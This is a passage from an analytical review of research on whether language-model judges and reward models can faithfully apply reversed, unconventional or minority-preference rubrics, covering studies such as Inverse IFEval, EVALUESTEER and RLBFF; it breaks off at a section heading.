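Bagaria and colleagues argue that these patterns do not reflect a limit in model capacity. That is hard to know because they tested only one judge, Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model released in 2024. The experiments show that it is a poor judge of HealthBench criteria in either direction, but they provide little evidence about whether a competent judge would refuse to reward what it normally penalises.

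### A "mischievous" rubric

*RPRA* (Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) gave a larger judge a fully reversed rubric. The paper is about getting small models to predict how well they will answer a question, so that they can pass the hard ones to a larger model. Its judge, Llama 3.3 70B, graded the answers of eleven models as "great", "ok" or "bad", and each model tried to predict its own grade before answering.

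The ordinary rubric had six criteria: accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, instruction following and formatting. For an appendix, Ashley and colleagues wrote a "mischievous" version that swapped the descriptions of "great" and "bad" for each criterion. Under this version, a "great" answer contained significant factual errors, missed the point of the question, left out key information, confused the reader, ignored its instructions and used the wrong format.

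The models predicted their grades less well under this rubric than under the ordinary one. Most still beat random guessing on most of the five datasets, which covered medicine, general facts, competition mathematics, scientific programming and university exam questions. Ashley and colleagues conclude that the models were partly using information about their own abilities or about how hard the questions were.

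This measures whether the judge's grades are predictable, and unfaithful grades can be predictable too. If the judge had ignored the reversal and graded as usual, the models could have predicted its grades about as well as before. If it had called everything "bad", they could have done even better by always predicting "bad". Both are plausible. When Ashley and colleagues tried GPT-OSS-120B as the judge with the ordinary rubric, it tended to give blanket grades.

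The models were also never given the rubric. They were given the question and a "report card" of the grades they had most often received on each dataset. If the cards for this experiment contained grades from the reversed rubric, a model could do well by copying them, even with no information about what earned a "great". If they still contained ordinary grades, success would suggest that the judge was partly grading by ordinary standards. According to the appendix, the experiment was repeated with the new rubric, which suggests that the cards were new too, but the appendix does not state this directly.

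The ordinary rubric and the mischievous, reversed one can also both grade the same answer "bad", because each gives a "great" only to a response that is "great" on all six criteria and a "bad" to a response that is "bad" on any one. For example, if an answer is clear, complete and well formatted but gets a major fact wrong, the ordinary rubric grades it "bad" for the error, and the mischievous rubric grades it "bad" for being clear. A judge that followed the mischievous rubric exactly would call nearly every answer "bad", since few answers fail in six ways at once. An exact reversal would also have to change the rule for combining criteria, so that one serious fault was enough for a "great".

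The judge may also have received conflicting instructions. Its standing instructions defined "great" as "accurate, helpful, concise", and Ashley and colleagues mention no change to them for this experiment, but the prompt told the judge to base its grades entirely on the rubric. If Llama did give good answers a "great", it might have been following the standing instructions. A response-by-response table of its grades under the two rubrics would show how far it followed the reversal, but the appendix reports only how well the models predicted those grades.

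### The nearest tests on stronger judges

Nobody appears to have published an experiment with pass/fail criteria reversed in this way and a stronger judge from 2025 or 2026, but a few studies have tested parts of the skill.

Part of following a reversed criterion is changing a verdict when the rule changes. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, asked judges whether an AI agent had behaved safely, first under a strict policy and then under a lenient one. The strict policy counted any violation, and the lenient one counted only clear and significant violations. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts, nearly always from unsafe to safe, as they should. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning changed at most 9.1% of verdicts beyond the judges' usual inconsistency across repeated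 runs.

The tests are not equivalent, although those figures look much better than Qwen's. Under a lenient policy a serious violation is still a violation, so there is no target of 100%. The judge also never has to approve anything harmful, because both policies treat safe behaviour as good. The result still shows that small commercial models from 2025 and 2026 respond in the right direction to the rule they are given.

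A reversed criterion often contains a "not" or a "without", so a judge must also understand negation. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, wrote criteria for counselling conversations in several forms with the same meaning. One version might require the counsellor to summarise the conversation in the final turn, and another might forbid ending that turn without a summary. On short test cases, six inexpensive recent models gave conflicting verdicts on 2.8% to 10.1% of equivalent pairs with English criteria and 3.8% to 24.3% with Korean criteria. Claude Opus 5.5, which also had reasoning switched on, never contradicted itself between the plain and negated versions in English, but did so in 3.5% of cases in Korean. Claude models may have had an advantage, because Claude drafted the materials and nobody reviewed them before the experiment.

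In one of the errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that the counsellor had summarised the conversation, but then failed the counsellor under the negated Korean criterion. Han and Kim describe this as inverting the rule. The error can't be default reversion, because the judge penalised a summary that was good by ordinary standards. A reversal test that used negated criteria would need to distinguish mistakes like this one from a preference for ordinary good answers.

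Other evidence suggests that good judges can handle criteria about faults. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, GPT-5 agreed with physicians more closely on criteria describing faults than on those describing merits (0.920 against 0.768 on a scale that corrects for chance). *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna closely matched human labels when it judged answers to negated questions one criterion at a time. In both studies the judge had to recognise a fault or an exclusion, but in neither was it told that the user wanted a bad answer.

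When a criterion describes a fault, the prompt has to make clear what a high score or "met" means. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), a Claude judge and GPT-5.4 scored how severely conversations contradicted a character's traits. Claude scored 222 conversations 8 or higher, and GPT-5.4 scored 218 of those below 3. According to the paper, the most likely explanation is that the rubric didn't specify whether 10 meant many contradictions or none. The grading prompt in *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, takes several paragraphs to explain that "met" on a negative criterion means the fault is present and the response should lose points. A rubric that rewards faults needs a similar explanation, except that it should say the response gains points for them.

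## Grading deliberate errors and answers to counterfactual tasks

In the HealthBench reversals, the criterion specified the change in what the judge should reward. With an unconventional task, the judge has to infer that change from the instruction. If the history teacher's request for three errors appears only in the task, the judge must work out that a wrong date counts in an essay's favour.

### Adding in base 9

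Zeng and colleagues tested this in 2023 with base-9 arithmetic, where a carried 1 is worth nine, so 5 + 8 is written 14 (one nine and four ones). Their example asks for 75 + 48 in base 9. One response correctly gets 134. The other adds in base 10 and gets 123, although each step is described as base 9. The judge must pick the response that follows the instruction better.

A control set uses the same sums with an instruction to work in base 10, which makes the base-10 working correct. Judges saw every pair in both orders, and a judge that guessed or always chose the same position would score 50%. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of 54 pairs.

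Zeng and colleagues kept only sums that GPT-4 got right with 16 worked examples in the prompt but wrong with none, one, two or four. They reasoned that the test would be too easy if GPT-4 could solve the sums, since it would then easily recognise the right answers. However, the judge doesn't have to solve the whole sum, because it can tell the two responses apart by checking whether 5 + 8 makes 13 or 14.

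The table gives GPT-4's accuracy as a judge. All the prompts included general rules, such as prioritizing whether a response honestly carries out the instruction.

| What GPT-4 did before choosing | Base 9 | Base 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 21.3% | 63.9% |
| Wrote out its reasoning | 22.2% | 84.3% |
| Reasoned about both orders and reconciled any conflict | 20.4% | 82.4% |
| Wrote its own criteria and its own answer | 93.5% | 94.4% |

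With the simpler prompts, GPT-4 scored far below 50% in base 9, which shows that it usually preferred the base-10 working rather than just guessing. A judge that ignored the base would choose the base-10 working equally often in both sets, and its two accuracies would add to 100%. With written reasoning, GPT-4 chose the base-10 working in 78% of the base-9 judgments and 84% of the base-10 judgments, so the specified base made little difference to its choice.

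It is odd that writing its own answer first helps the judge so much, because Zeng and colleagues picked sums that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. A wrong solution may still have contained the one correct step the judge needed. Or the criteria may have helped, by making the judge state that the sum had to be in base 9. On these sets, the paper reports results only for the criteria and the judge's own answer combined, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

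Most of the weaker judges could not grade the sums in either base. ChatGPT, with only the general rules, scored exactly 50% on both sets because it chose the same position every time. PaLM 2, however, scored 92.6% in base 10 but only 52.8% in base 9 with the prompt that worked best for GPT-4. These models are all from 2023, so their scores are a poor guide to the judges in use now.

### When the task asks for an unhelpful answer

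In another of their tests, Zeng and colleagues took instructions that came with a helpful response and asked GPT-4 to write an unhelpful one for each. They then prefixed each instruction with a request for an unhelpful response. The control set has the same pairs without the prefix. With only the general rules in the prompt, the judges' accuracy was as follows.

| Judge | Task asks for an unhelpful response | Task asks for a helpful response |
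|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| PaLM 2 | 80.5% | 98.3% |
| ChatGPT (June 2023) | 20.3% | 99.2% |
| Falcon-180B | 9.3% | 97.5% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 5.9% | 99.2% |

LLaMA-2 almost always identified the helpful response but still chose it when the instruction asked for the other one, a very clear case of default reversion. ChatGPT's score is harder to interpret because Zeng and colleagues again kept pairs that ChatGPT-based judges tended to get wrong.

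Some judges did worse when asked to write out their reasoning. PaLM 2 fell from 80.5% to 51.7%, and the March 2023 version of ChatGPT fell from 84.7% to 29.7%. Their reasoning often left out the prefix and then argued soundly for the helpful response.

GPT-4's 97.5% shows that it preferred a bad answer when the task asked for one. Its 21.3% in base 9 was therefore probably due to difficulty telling which working was really in base 9, so it chose the one with familiar arithmetic. The teacher needs a judge that can both treat errors as the goal and find them in the essay.

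Someone who asks for a set number of deliberate errors needs a judge that can count them. Zeng and colleagues tested a similar ability with 89 instructions that set a verbal constraint, such as using exactly 23 words or avoiding the letter "f", and let the writer sacrifice quality to meet it. The compliant response came from a weak model, and the other was usually better written. GPT-4 chose correctly 46.6% of the time with the general rules and 55.6% when its own criteria and answer were added. The test had no control set, so these scores could reflect poor counting, a preference for polished writing, or both.

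### Eight ways to go against a convention

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) built a larger and more recent collection, *Inverse IFEval*, which has 1,012 questions, half in Chinese and half in English. They listed conventions in assistants' fine-tuning data, such as answering correctly and commenting code, and then wrote instructions that go against them.

| Type | Questions | What a good response does |
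|---|---|---|
| Intentional textual flaws | 86 | Contains exactly the typos or other flaws requested |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | 186 | Gets a set number of easy questions wrong |
| Counterfactual answering | 108 | Answers from a passage that contradicts the facts |
| Code without comments | 198 | Works, but has no comments |
| Counter-conventional formatting | 82 | Gives, say, ten pieces of advice without a list or paragraph breaks |
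| Question correction | 90 | Points out that none of the options is right |
| Instructional induction | 154 | Notices that a familiar-looking puzzle asks something else |
| Mid-turn instruction modification | 108 | Ignores requests that the prompt later withdraws |

One request for textual flaws asks for an explanation of why we stop at red lights and go at green ones, in exactly three sentences, with one typo in the first, two in the second and three in the third. Claude Opus 4's answer had four typos in the third sentence. A judge that checked only that the answer contained typos could pass it, just as a careless judge could pass a history essay with nine errors.

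A typical prompt for deliberately incorrect answers contains ten easy questions, such as who wrote *Hamlet* and what a baby dog is called, and an instruction to get only five right. The model may choose which five to get wrong, so a judge can't just compare its answers with a fixed list. The judge has to mark each answer as true or false and pass the response only if exactly five are true.

In one example of counterfactual answering, a passage about the Sherlock Holmes stories claims that H. G. Wells wrote *The Hound of the Baskervilles*. The model must answer from the passage alone without correcting it, so the right answer is Wells.

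Textual flaws, incorrect answers and counterfactual answers make up 380 of the questions, or 38%. In some of the other types, a good response is also good by ordinary standards. For example, a multiple-choice question might ask how many televisions two workshops make in 20 days if one assembles 36 a day and the other 40. If the options run from 1,516 to 1,519, the correct answer of 1,520 is missing, and almost any judge that did the sum would reward a model for pointing this out. A judge's accuracy on the whole collection therefore mixes cases where it has to reward something it would normally penalise with cases where it doesn't.

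### From 88% to 98%

Zhang and colleagues checked their judge by comparing its scores with scores verified by human experts, using two model responses for each question. The judge matched the experts 88% of the time at first and 98% after three changes.

One change was to choose a judge for each type of question instead of using the same one for everything. Zhang and colleagues tried several leading models on each type and kept the most accurate.

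They also chose a separate prompt template for each type, because the types differ in how much context the judge needs. A judge checking code for comments needs little besides the code, but a judge grading a response to a prompt that repeatedly withdraws its own requests needs the whole prompt. Prompts of this type are several times as long as those of any other.

Third, Zhang and colleagues changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the judge receives before each case. They added a fuller explanation of the scoring logic for each type and a few examples of correct scoring.

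The original 12% error rate may include ordinary slips, such as miscounted typos, as well as default reversion. The paper gives no accuracy for the same judge on matched conventional tasks, which would help separate the two, and doesn't break down the judge's mistakes by type or direction. Reversion would be a good explanation if most of the mistakes were failing marks for responses that had made the requested errors, but not if most were passes for responses with the wrong number of errors.

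The judges also had more help than a bare instruction would give the teacher's judge. Experts designed a detailed rubric for each question and tested it in pilot evaluations, and each question has a reference answer. So the 98% mostly measures how well a judge can apply an unusual standard that is already spelled out. GPT-4o's trouble with false answer keys showed that even this isn't trivial.

Zhang and colleagues don't mention testing the final set-up on separate responses. If they chose the judges and templates using the same responses that produced the 98%, that figure is somewhat too high, though this is unlikely to account for the whole ten-point rise. They also don't report how much each change contributed.

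The scores that the tuned judges gave to different models also indicate that, with a good rubric, the judge for this question type rewarded mistakes. On the 93 English questions that ask for incorrect answers, o3-mini scored 93.91% and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0.00%. A judge that reverted to ordinary standards would probably have produced these scores only if o3-mini had answered nearly everything correctly and DeepSeek-V3.1 had failed even easy questions, such as those about baby dogs. The paper also lists as a failure a response in which Doubao-1.6-Thinking, a ByteDance model, answered all five of its questions correctly when it was supposed to get only one right.

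### Producing errors and recognising them

Models differ enormously in how well they can get things wrong on purpose. These are some of the scores on deliberately incorrect answers.

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 93.91% | 93.19% |
| Claude Opus 4, thinking | 90.32% | 97.49% |
| GPT-5, high | 75.27% | 77.78% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 58.42% | 94.62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.62% | 13.62% |
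| Qwen3-235B, instruct | 21.86% | 20.43% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.00% | 26.16% |

The two Qwen3 models are the most useful comparison, because they are the same size and differ mainly in whether the model reasons before it answers. A model that reasons can choose which questions to get wrong before it answers any of them, while one that doesn't has to keep count as it answers. Zhang and colleagues don't explain DeepSeek-V3.1's score of zero, but its 26.16% on the Chinese versions suggests that it has at least some ability to do the task.

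Some of the low scores may come from how models read the prompt. "You can only get 5 of them correct" is an odd way to ask for five mistakes, and a model might take it as a prediction or a warning.

Most models can follow these unusual instructions at least occasionally. When Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each question and kept the best, four of the five models they tried reached or approached 90% on the whole benchmark. But the judge chose the best response, so each extra response gave it another chance to pass a bad one. If it wrongly passed 1% of bad responses, independently each time, a model that failed a question all 32 times would still be credited with a success more than a quarter of the time.

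Inverse IFEval doesn't give models the same questions with ordinary instructions, so a low score could also mean that a model found the underlying task hard. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, supply this comparison for five Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Each model did every item normally and then again with an instruction to pick a wrong option, give the opposite sentiment, or return twice the correct number. Their failure rate counts only items that the model can do:

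failure rate = items with the true answer under both instructions ÷ items with the true answer under the ordinary instruction

On reading questions for middle-school pupils, the smallest model failed 95.72% of the time. Random choice among the four options would fail about 25% of the time, so the model almost completely ignored the request for a wrong answer. The largest model's failure rate was 4.15%, and on two sets of science questions it was below 1.5%. However, on one set of arithmetic problems, the largest model returned the original number instead of its double more often than the 9-billion-parameter model did.

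For the multiple-choice questions, Farajidizaji and Raina took the option letter to which the model gave the highest probability, so the model could not reason first. A fairly small recent model can therefore give a wrong answer on request without reasoning. This suggests that models without reasoning do badly on Inverse IFEval's version partly because they have to get an exact number wrong, and not only because they tend to give correct answers.

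Newer models have improved only modestly on Inverse IFEval overall. The best overall score in the original English results was 75.66%, from o3-high. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0* page, which covers models from late 2025 and early 2026, lists 80.9 for Gemini 3 Flash, 79.6 for Gemini 3 Pro, 78.9 for Seed2.0 Pro, 72.4 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 72.3 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5 had scored 73.72 in English and 76.02 in Chinese, so GPT-5.2 was no better than its predecessor. ByteDance helped create the benchmark and sells Seed2.0 Pro. The page doesn't break the new scores down by type, so it is unclear whether models have got better at deliberate errors in particular.

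Later benchmarks observe a model's habits before testing whether it can go against them. Inverse IFEval assumes that all models share the same conventions, but a model that rarely uses bullet points doesn't have to change its habits when a prompt forbids them. *ReFormBench* (2026) first collects each model's answer without any formatting instruction, then asks for formatting that the answer lacks. According to the same paper, Harness-IF (Huang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for coding agents, observing what they do before giving them the rule. An experiment on judges could likewise start by recording the grades they give without a rubric.

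A model that fails to produce such output may still be able to recognise it. GPT-4 scored 93.5% when judging base-9 sums that it mostly couldn't solve without many worked examples. In a question from Inverse IFEval, a cup full of water weighs 150 grams, and 100 grams once two-thirds of the water is gone. Claude Opus 4 correctly worked out that the empty cup weighs 75 grams, noted that this was not among the options, and chose 45 grams anyway. As a judge, it might well have rejected a response that did the same.

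The tuned judges' 98% is also far above the best model's score for producing the responses. But Zhang and colleagues don't name the judges, and a judge with a rubric and a reference answer has an easier task than a model that has only the question.

Whether the ability carries over probably depends on why the model failed. If it understood the request but reverted to true answers while writing, it could still grade someone else's attempt. If it misread the request, it would probably misread it again as a judge, unless the rubric explained the request. A judge can do very badly when it has to take the standard from the instruction alone, as LLaMA-2 did when it scored 5.9% on requests for unhelpful answers. A direct test would be to have DeepSeek-V3.1 grade o3-mini's deliberately wrong answers with and without a detailed rubric.

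## Unusual styles and minority preferences

A rubric can ask for something unusual that readers wouldn't normally count as a fault. The history teacher might want a terse, cold essay on the Terror so that her pupils can practise making it livelier. Another user might want ornate prose, tentative answers, or advice that fits religious beliefs few raters share. The judge has to use the rubric to work out which qualities are wanted, then decide which response has more of them.

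### Ignoring a preference and misjudging what fits it

Suppose the teacher's judge must choose between two essays. One gives dates and death tolls in 60 words. The other spends 300 words on the prisoners' last letters, in a pitying tone. The short essay fits her rubric. The judge might pick the long one because it is more engaging, which ignores her preference for a cold style. It might also pick the long one because it counts the many mentions of executions as cold, which applies her preference but confuses a grim subject with a cold style.

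The judge's explanation may suggest which mistake it made, but a model's stated reasons don't always match what caused its choice. A better test is to keep the same two essays and reverse the preference.

| Choice when the user wants terse and cold | Choice when the user wants long and warm | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Short essay | Long essay | Follows the preference |
| Long essay | Long essay | Ignores the preference and likes the long essay |
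| Short essay | Short essay | Ignores the preference and likes the short essay |
| Long essay | Short essay | Accepts the preference but misjudges which essay fits it |

A single pair proves little, since chance can produce any of these rows. Over many pairs, a judge that ignores the preference is right for one of two users with opposite tastes, while a judge that misjudges the fit is wrong for both. A judge that is right 75% of the time across such users could therefore be ignoring the preference on half the pairs or misjudging the fit on a quarter of them.

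### Choosing for 288 invented users

In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges and reward models can choose for users who differ in both values and style preferences. They picked 18 respondents from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, who differed in whether they were traditional or secular and whether they cared mainly about security or self-expression. They combined each respondent with 16 sets of style preferences to create 288 users.

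For each of 24 questions from real chatbot conversations, GPT-4o wrote two replies that leaned towards opposite answers to a related survey item, without mentioning the survey. The replies were then rewritten using prompts that produced contrasting styles.

| Style | Contrast | Average difference between the versions |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Verbose or concise | 217.9 words against 49.1 |
| Reading difficulty | High or low | School grade level of 21.9 against 10.8 |
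| Confidence | High or low | Rate of hedging words of 0.003 against 0.069 |
| Warmth | Warm or cold | Sentiment score of 0.971 against 0.701 |

Two stances in two styles make four responses, which can form six pairs. Four of those pairs differ in stance, and the other two differ only in style. With 24 questions and four kinds of style, that comes to 576 pairs. Asking about each pair on behalf of each of the 288 users gives the paper's total of 165,888 comparisons.

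Ghate and colleagues tested four judges (GPT-4.1-Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) and two 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward models. Accuracy was 42% with no information about the user, about 75% for the best model with the full profile, and over 99% with only the preferences relevant to the question.

The 42% is puzzling because a model with no information about the user should get half the answers right on perfectly balanced data, whatever its own preferences. The data was probably not perfectly balanced.

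The 99% shows that a strong judge can answer these questions, but not that the six models could. Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations for which GPT-4.1 always chose correctly when it saw just the relevant preferences, and none of their eleven prompting conditions for the six models showed the relevant preferences alone. Some of the missing 25 points may come from the difficulty of finding the relevant preference in a long profile, and some from the models being weaker than GPT-4.1.

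The profiles were long, with about 200 statements of values and four of style. In the paper's worked example, a user asks, "Should I believe in God?" The user's profile covers neighbours, immigration, bribery and the World Bank, and mentions somewhere in the middle that God is not important in the user's life. One response explains that some people find guidance in faith while others find meaning in relationships, hobbies or secular philosophy. The other describes belief as a source of purpose and strength. Both are verbose, so the judge can't choose between them by the user's preference for detailed answers and has to find the one statement about God.

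GPT-4.1-Mini sometimes failed to apply a user's preferences. For one secular user, it chose a reply that affirmed faith when it answered directly, but when it reasoned first, it noticed the user's statement about God and chose the other reply. It had apparently overlooked the preference when answering directly, since it could apply the preference after finding it. Reasoning before answering raised GPT-4.1-Mini's accuracy by 5 to 6 points when the profile included values, and Qwen's by 2 to 4. Llama did not improve, and neither did Gemini, which had a tight limit on its output.

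These gains are well short of 25 points, so either brief reasoning often misses the relevant statement or the models have other problems too. Users with opposite preferences saw the same pairs, so the data could show how often a model ignored the profile. But the paper reports accuracy by model, style and group of users, not how often a model's choice changed with the user's preference.

### When style and values conflict

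Without a profile, the models tended to choose longer, colder and harder-to-read responses, though Gemini preferred concise ones and GPT-4.1-Mini also favoured confident ones. Their choices leaned towards secular views, such as treating God as unimportant and putting little weight on national pride.

A style that sounds odd to a person may suit a language-model judge well. For example, a user who wants cold, ornate prose is asking for roughly what these judges choose by default. A user who wants a short, plain, warm and tentative answer is asking for something that goes against their default standard.

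However, the models' errors do not seem to come mostly from falling back on their own secular views. If they did, the models would have been much more accurate for secular users than for traditional ones, but the difference was only 1 to 2 points. This comparison is rough, because a respondent who is secular overall can still hold traditional views on some questions.

In the conflict cases, one response matched the user's values in a style the user disliked, and the other matched the style but not the values. When the prompt included both sets of preferences without ranking them, all six models chose the style match more often. The average gap was 32.83 percentage points, or roughly 66% to 34%, and for one of the Skywork reward models it was 46.6 points.

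The imbalance in the profiles could have caused this, since a single relevant value is easy to miss among 200. But when Ghate and colleagues cut the profile to four statements of each kind, including at least one relevant value, the models still favoured style.

The judges followed the user's stated preference on style at the expense of another stated preference, perhaps because it is easier to see that an answer is short than that it is secular. The judges' own taste in style does not explain this, because the users' tastes covered every combination equally. A judge's liking for long answers would favour the style match for half of the users and count against it for the other half.

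This is not clearly a mistake either, because the prompt did not say which preference should take priority. As in the cases Pan and colleagues studied, the instructions do not determine a winner. The benchmark nevertheless counts the response that matches the user's values as correct, which lowers the models' scores in the unranked condition. Accuracy improved when the prompt stated which preference took priority. If the teacher cares more about coldness than length, it should help to tell the judge.

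### Principles that three annotators share

The Skywork models had to infer from a profile what the user wanted. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead trained reward models to score whether a response satisfies a given short written principle, such as "clarity of expression". It also introduced PrincipleBench, which tests how well reward models do this.

Wang and colleagues started with existing annotations in which people had marked responses for seven faults, including incorrect information, repetition and replying in the wrong language. They reworded each fault as a positive principle, so "contains repetitions" became "avoidance of repetition". They kept only labels on which all three of a response's annotators agreed, then selected pairs in which one response satisfied the principle and the other did not. This left 487 items covering general chat, science and mathematics,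 code, and 13 natural languages.

These are some of the scores:

| Reward model | Takes a written principle | Items correct |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible Principles, scalar | Yes | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | No | 89.7% |
| Bradley-Terry | No | 89.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | No | 87.5% |
| Flexible Principles, generative | Yes | 83.8% |
| RewardAnything-8B | Yes | 73.5% |
| R3-Qwen3-14B | Yes | 67.2% |

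Wang and colleagues trained the two "Flexible Principles" models to follow principles. The scalar version outputs a score straight away, while the generative version reasons first. The Bradley-Terry model is a standard reward model that they trained on preferences over similar data.

The Bradley-Terry result matters most for rubric fidelity because this model scores within 2.1 points (about ten items) of the best model without being given the principle. As with agreement on ordinary rubrics, a model can score well here just by recognising general quality.

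If all seven principles were reversed, the Bradley-Terry model would choose wrongly on 89.5% of the items. It is unclear from the scalar Flexible Principles model's 91.6% whether that model would do better.

Wang and colleagues do not report a separate test of negated principles. All seven principles in PrincipleBench favor qualities most readers want. Some of them, like some in the training data, are worded negatively, such as "avoidance of repetition", but these still favor what most readers want. A test of negation would use a principle that reverses the usual preference, such as "presence of repetition".

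The paper's JudgeBench results add to the doubt. JudgeBench mostly tests whether a model can identify the correct answer, but Wang and colleagues gave their reward models the principle "ethical compliance" for its reasoning questions. The scalar model still chose the better response 74.5% of the time. It scored 69.4% on the same questions when they used "accuracy of information" for the whole benchmark. The percentages are consistent with 98 items, so the difference is five answers and could be chance. But a model that picks sound reasoning under a principle about ethics must be scoring something more general than that principle.

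The requirement for agreement also limits what PrincipleBench can measure. It keeps annotation errors out of the test, but it also removes any judgement that one annotator in three would dispute. Wang and colleagues filtered the training data in a similar way. They extracted about 1.2 million principles from annotators' written comments and kept only the 100,000 or so that closely matched a principle from each of the other annotators who reviewed the response. This filter would have excluded an objection to a response's cheerful tone if only one annotator raised it.

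### Where raters disagree

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected enough ratings to study disagreement directly. They had 25 people rate 15 responses to each of 50 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a pun, on a scale from 1 to 5. They compared the average human rating of each response with scores from six reward models and two judge models, GPT-4o and Prometheus. Each judge scored the responses once for overall quality and once for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty.

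Across all 750 responses, the average correlation with the human ratings was 0.330 for the reward models and 0.305 for the judges. GPT-4o did best among the judges, at 0.434 when it scored overall quality. Jiang and colleagues report that alignment with human ratings drops substantially where annotators disagree, under several measures of disagreement, but their own figures are less consistent than this suggests.

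| How they measured disagreement | Reward models, 120 most disputed | Reward models, 30 most disputed | Judges, 120 most disputed | Judges, 30 most disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of ratings (entropy) | 0.292 | −0.073 | 0.287 | 0.070 |
| Share of raters outside the majority | 0.363 | 0.378 | 0.338 | 0.188 |
| Agreement corrected for chance | 0.231 | 0.208 | 0.278 | 0.316 |

The correlations almost disappear on the most disputed responses when disagreement is measured by entropy. When it is measured by the share of raters outside the majority, the reward models do slightly better than on the full set, and the judges' results barely change on the chance-corrected measure. With only 30 responses, a judge whose scores were unrelated to the ratings could easily show a correlation of 0.3 in either direction, so the last column for each group is weak evidence.

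Correlations would fall somewhat on disputed responses even if the judges scored all responses equally well. When raters split between 1 and 5, the average is near 3. Disputed responses therefore tend to have similar averages, so there is less variation for the judge's scores to track. The same problem affects the paper's finding that correlations fall among responses of similar quality. GPT-4o's correlation dropped from 0.434 to 0.277 when Jiang and colleagues removed the responses with unusually high or low ratings, but a narrower range of quality would lower the correlation for almost any judge.

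Nobody told the judges whose taste to follow. If 15 people love a pun and 10 hate it, the experiment compares the judge's score with the average of all 25. A judge that agreed with the 10 would do badly on this measure, and a judge that could follow either group on request would get no credit for that ability. The results show that a judge's default standard is a poor guide to average taste in open-ended writing, but not whether the judge could apply a written description of a minority taste.

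The paper is better known for claiming that different models produce very similar outputs. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the published evidence does not establish this. None of the three claims they examine is about the judges.

Another approach is to learn each person's taste from examples. In *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained judges on individual experts' verdicts about qualities of stories, such as originality. Their method matched the individual experts better than ordinary fine-tuning did, and they recommend it for cases where annotators disagree. This suggests that models can learn a minority taste from a person's past verdicts, though the task is harder for a developer who has only a paragraph describing that taste.

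### Unconventional stories

People most often want something out of the ordinary in creative writing, and judges are unreliable at recognising it. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a judge scored stories by people and by language models on 11 aspects of creativity. Its scores differed significantly from human ratings on all 11, and it gave every AI-written story full marks for originality. A judge that gives all these stories the same score can't help someone find the strangest of a hundred.

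The judge in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) rated most plots as unoriginal. When the test required high marks for both logic and originality, it appears to have passed only 3 of the 150 samples that counted as creative and none of the other 150. The same study had a judge assess whether solutions to problems were conventional, then changed the word to "unconventional". The verdicts should simply have flipped, but the judge's overall preferences shifted with the wording.

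A common worry is that training a raw model to be an assistant also makes it prefer predictable prose. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this on two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at each stage of their training. Every version wrote very short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. They measured each story's predictability by how much probability another language model gave to each successive piece of text.

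Training made the models' own writing more predictable, by about 7% to 9% for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% for Zephyr, but it hardly changed their preferences as judges. When the judges were asked which story was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by even one percentage point in the main estimates. Because there were only ten writing prompts, the true increase could be as much as about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. Training is therefore unlikely to add a strong bias against unpredictable writing in these models. It did make the judges more sensitive to the order in which the two stories appeared and to their length, and the sensitivity to length is a problem for anyone who wants terse stories.

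Nik Khah and Bahreini first checked whether each judge preferred a story to the same words in random order. All the judges passed when asked which text was better. When asked which was more *creative*, the raw models still passed, but every trained judge failed. One version of Zephyr chose the scrambled words 87% of the time.

That version of Zephyr seems to have applied the creativity criterion but counted gibberish as creative. Its choice depended on which word the question used, so it was not ignoring the criterion, and it judged each pair in both orders, so it was not just favouring one position. Some of the other trained judges mostly chose whichever text appeared in a particular position instead of comparing the texts.

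With intact stories, the choice of word made much less difference. Replacing "better" with "creative" changed the judges' lean towards or away from predictable stories by at most about 1.6 percentage points on a typical pair. The judges may have ignored the new criterion, or they may have applied it and found that the less predictable stories weren't more creative. Predictability isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because an unpredictable story may be inventive or merely incoherent. If the rubric named a visible feature, such as having no dialogue or making every sentence a question, it would at least be possible to check which story meets the criterion.

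## Why judges fall back on ordinary standards

In one case from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), a rubric required an AI agent to write its output for the user in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro, acting as judge, accepted English because it matched the user's prompt. The paper describes this as replacing the explicit rubric with a general norm about matching the user's language. This is a clear case of a judge falling back on an ordinary standard, but a single chosen example doesn't show how common the mistake is.

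It also doesn't explain why the judge made the mistake. The pull of familiar numbers that Kim and colleagues measured can't be the reason, because the judge's verdict was either "satisfied" or "not satisfied". Several other explanations are possible, and they predict different things about which unusual rubrics a judge will get wrong.

### Criterion bleed

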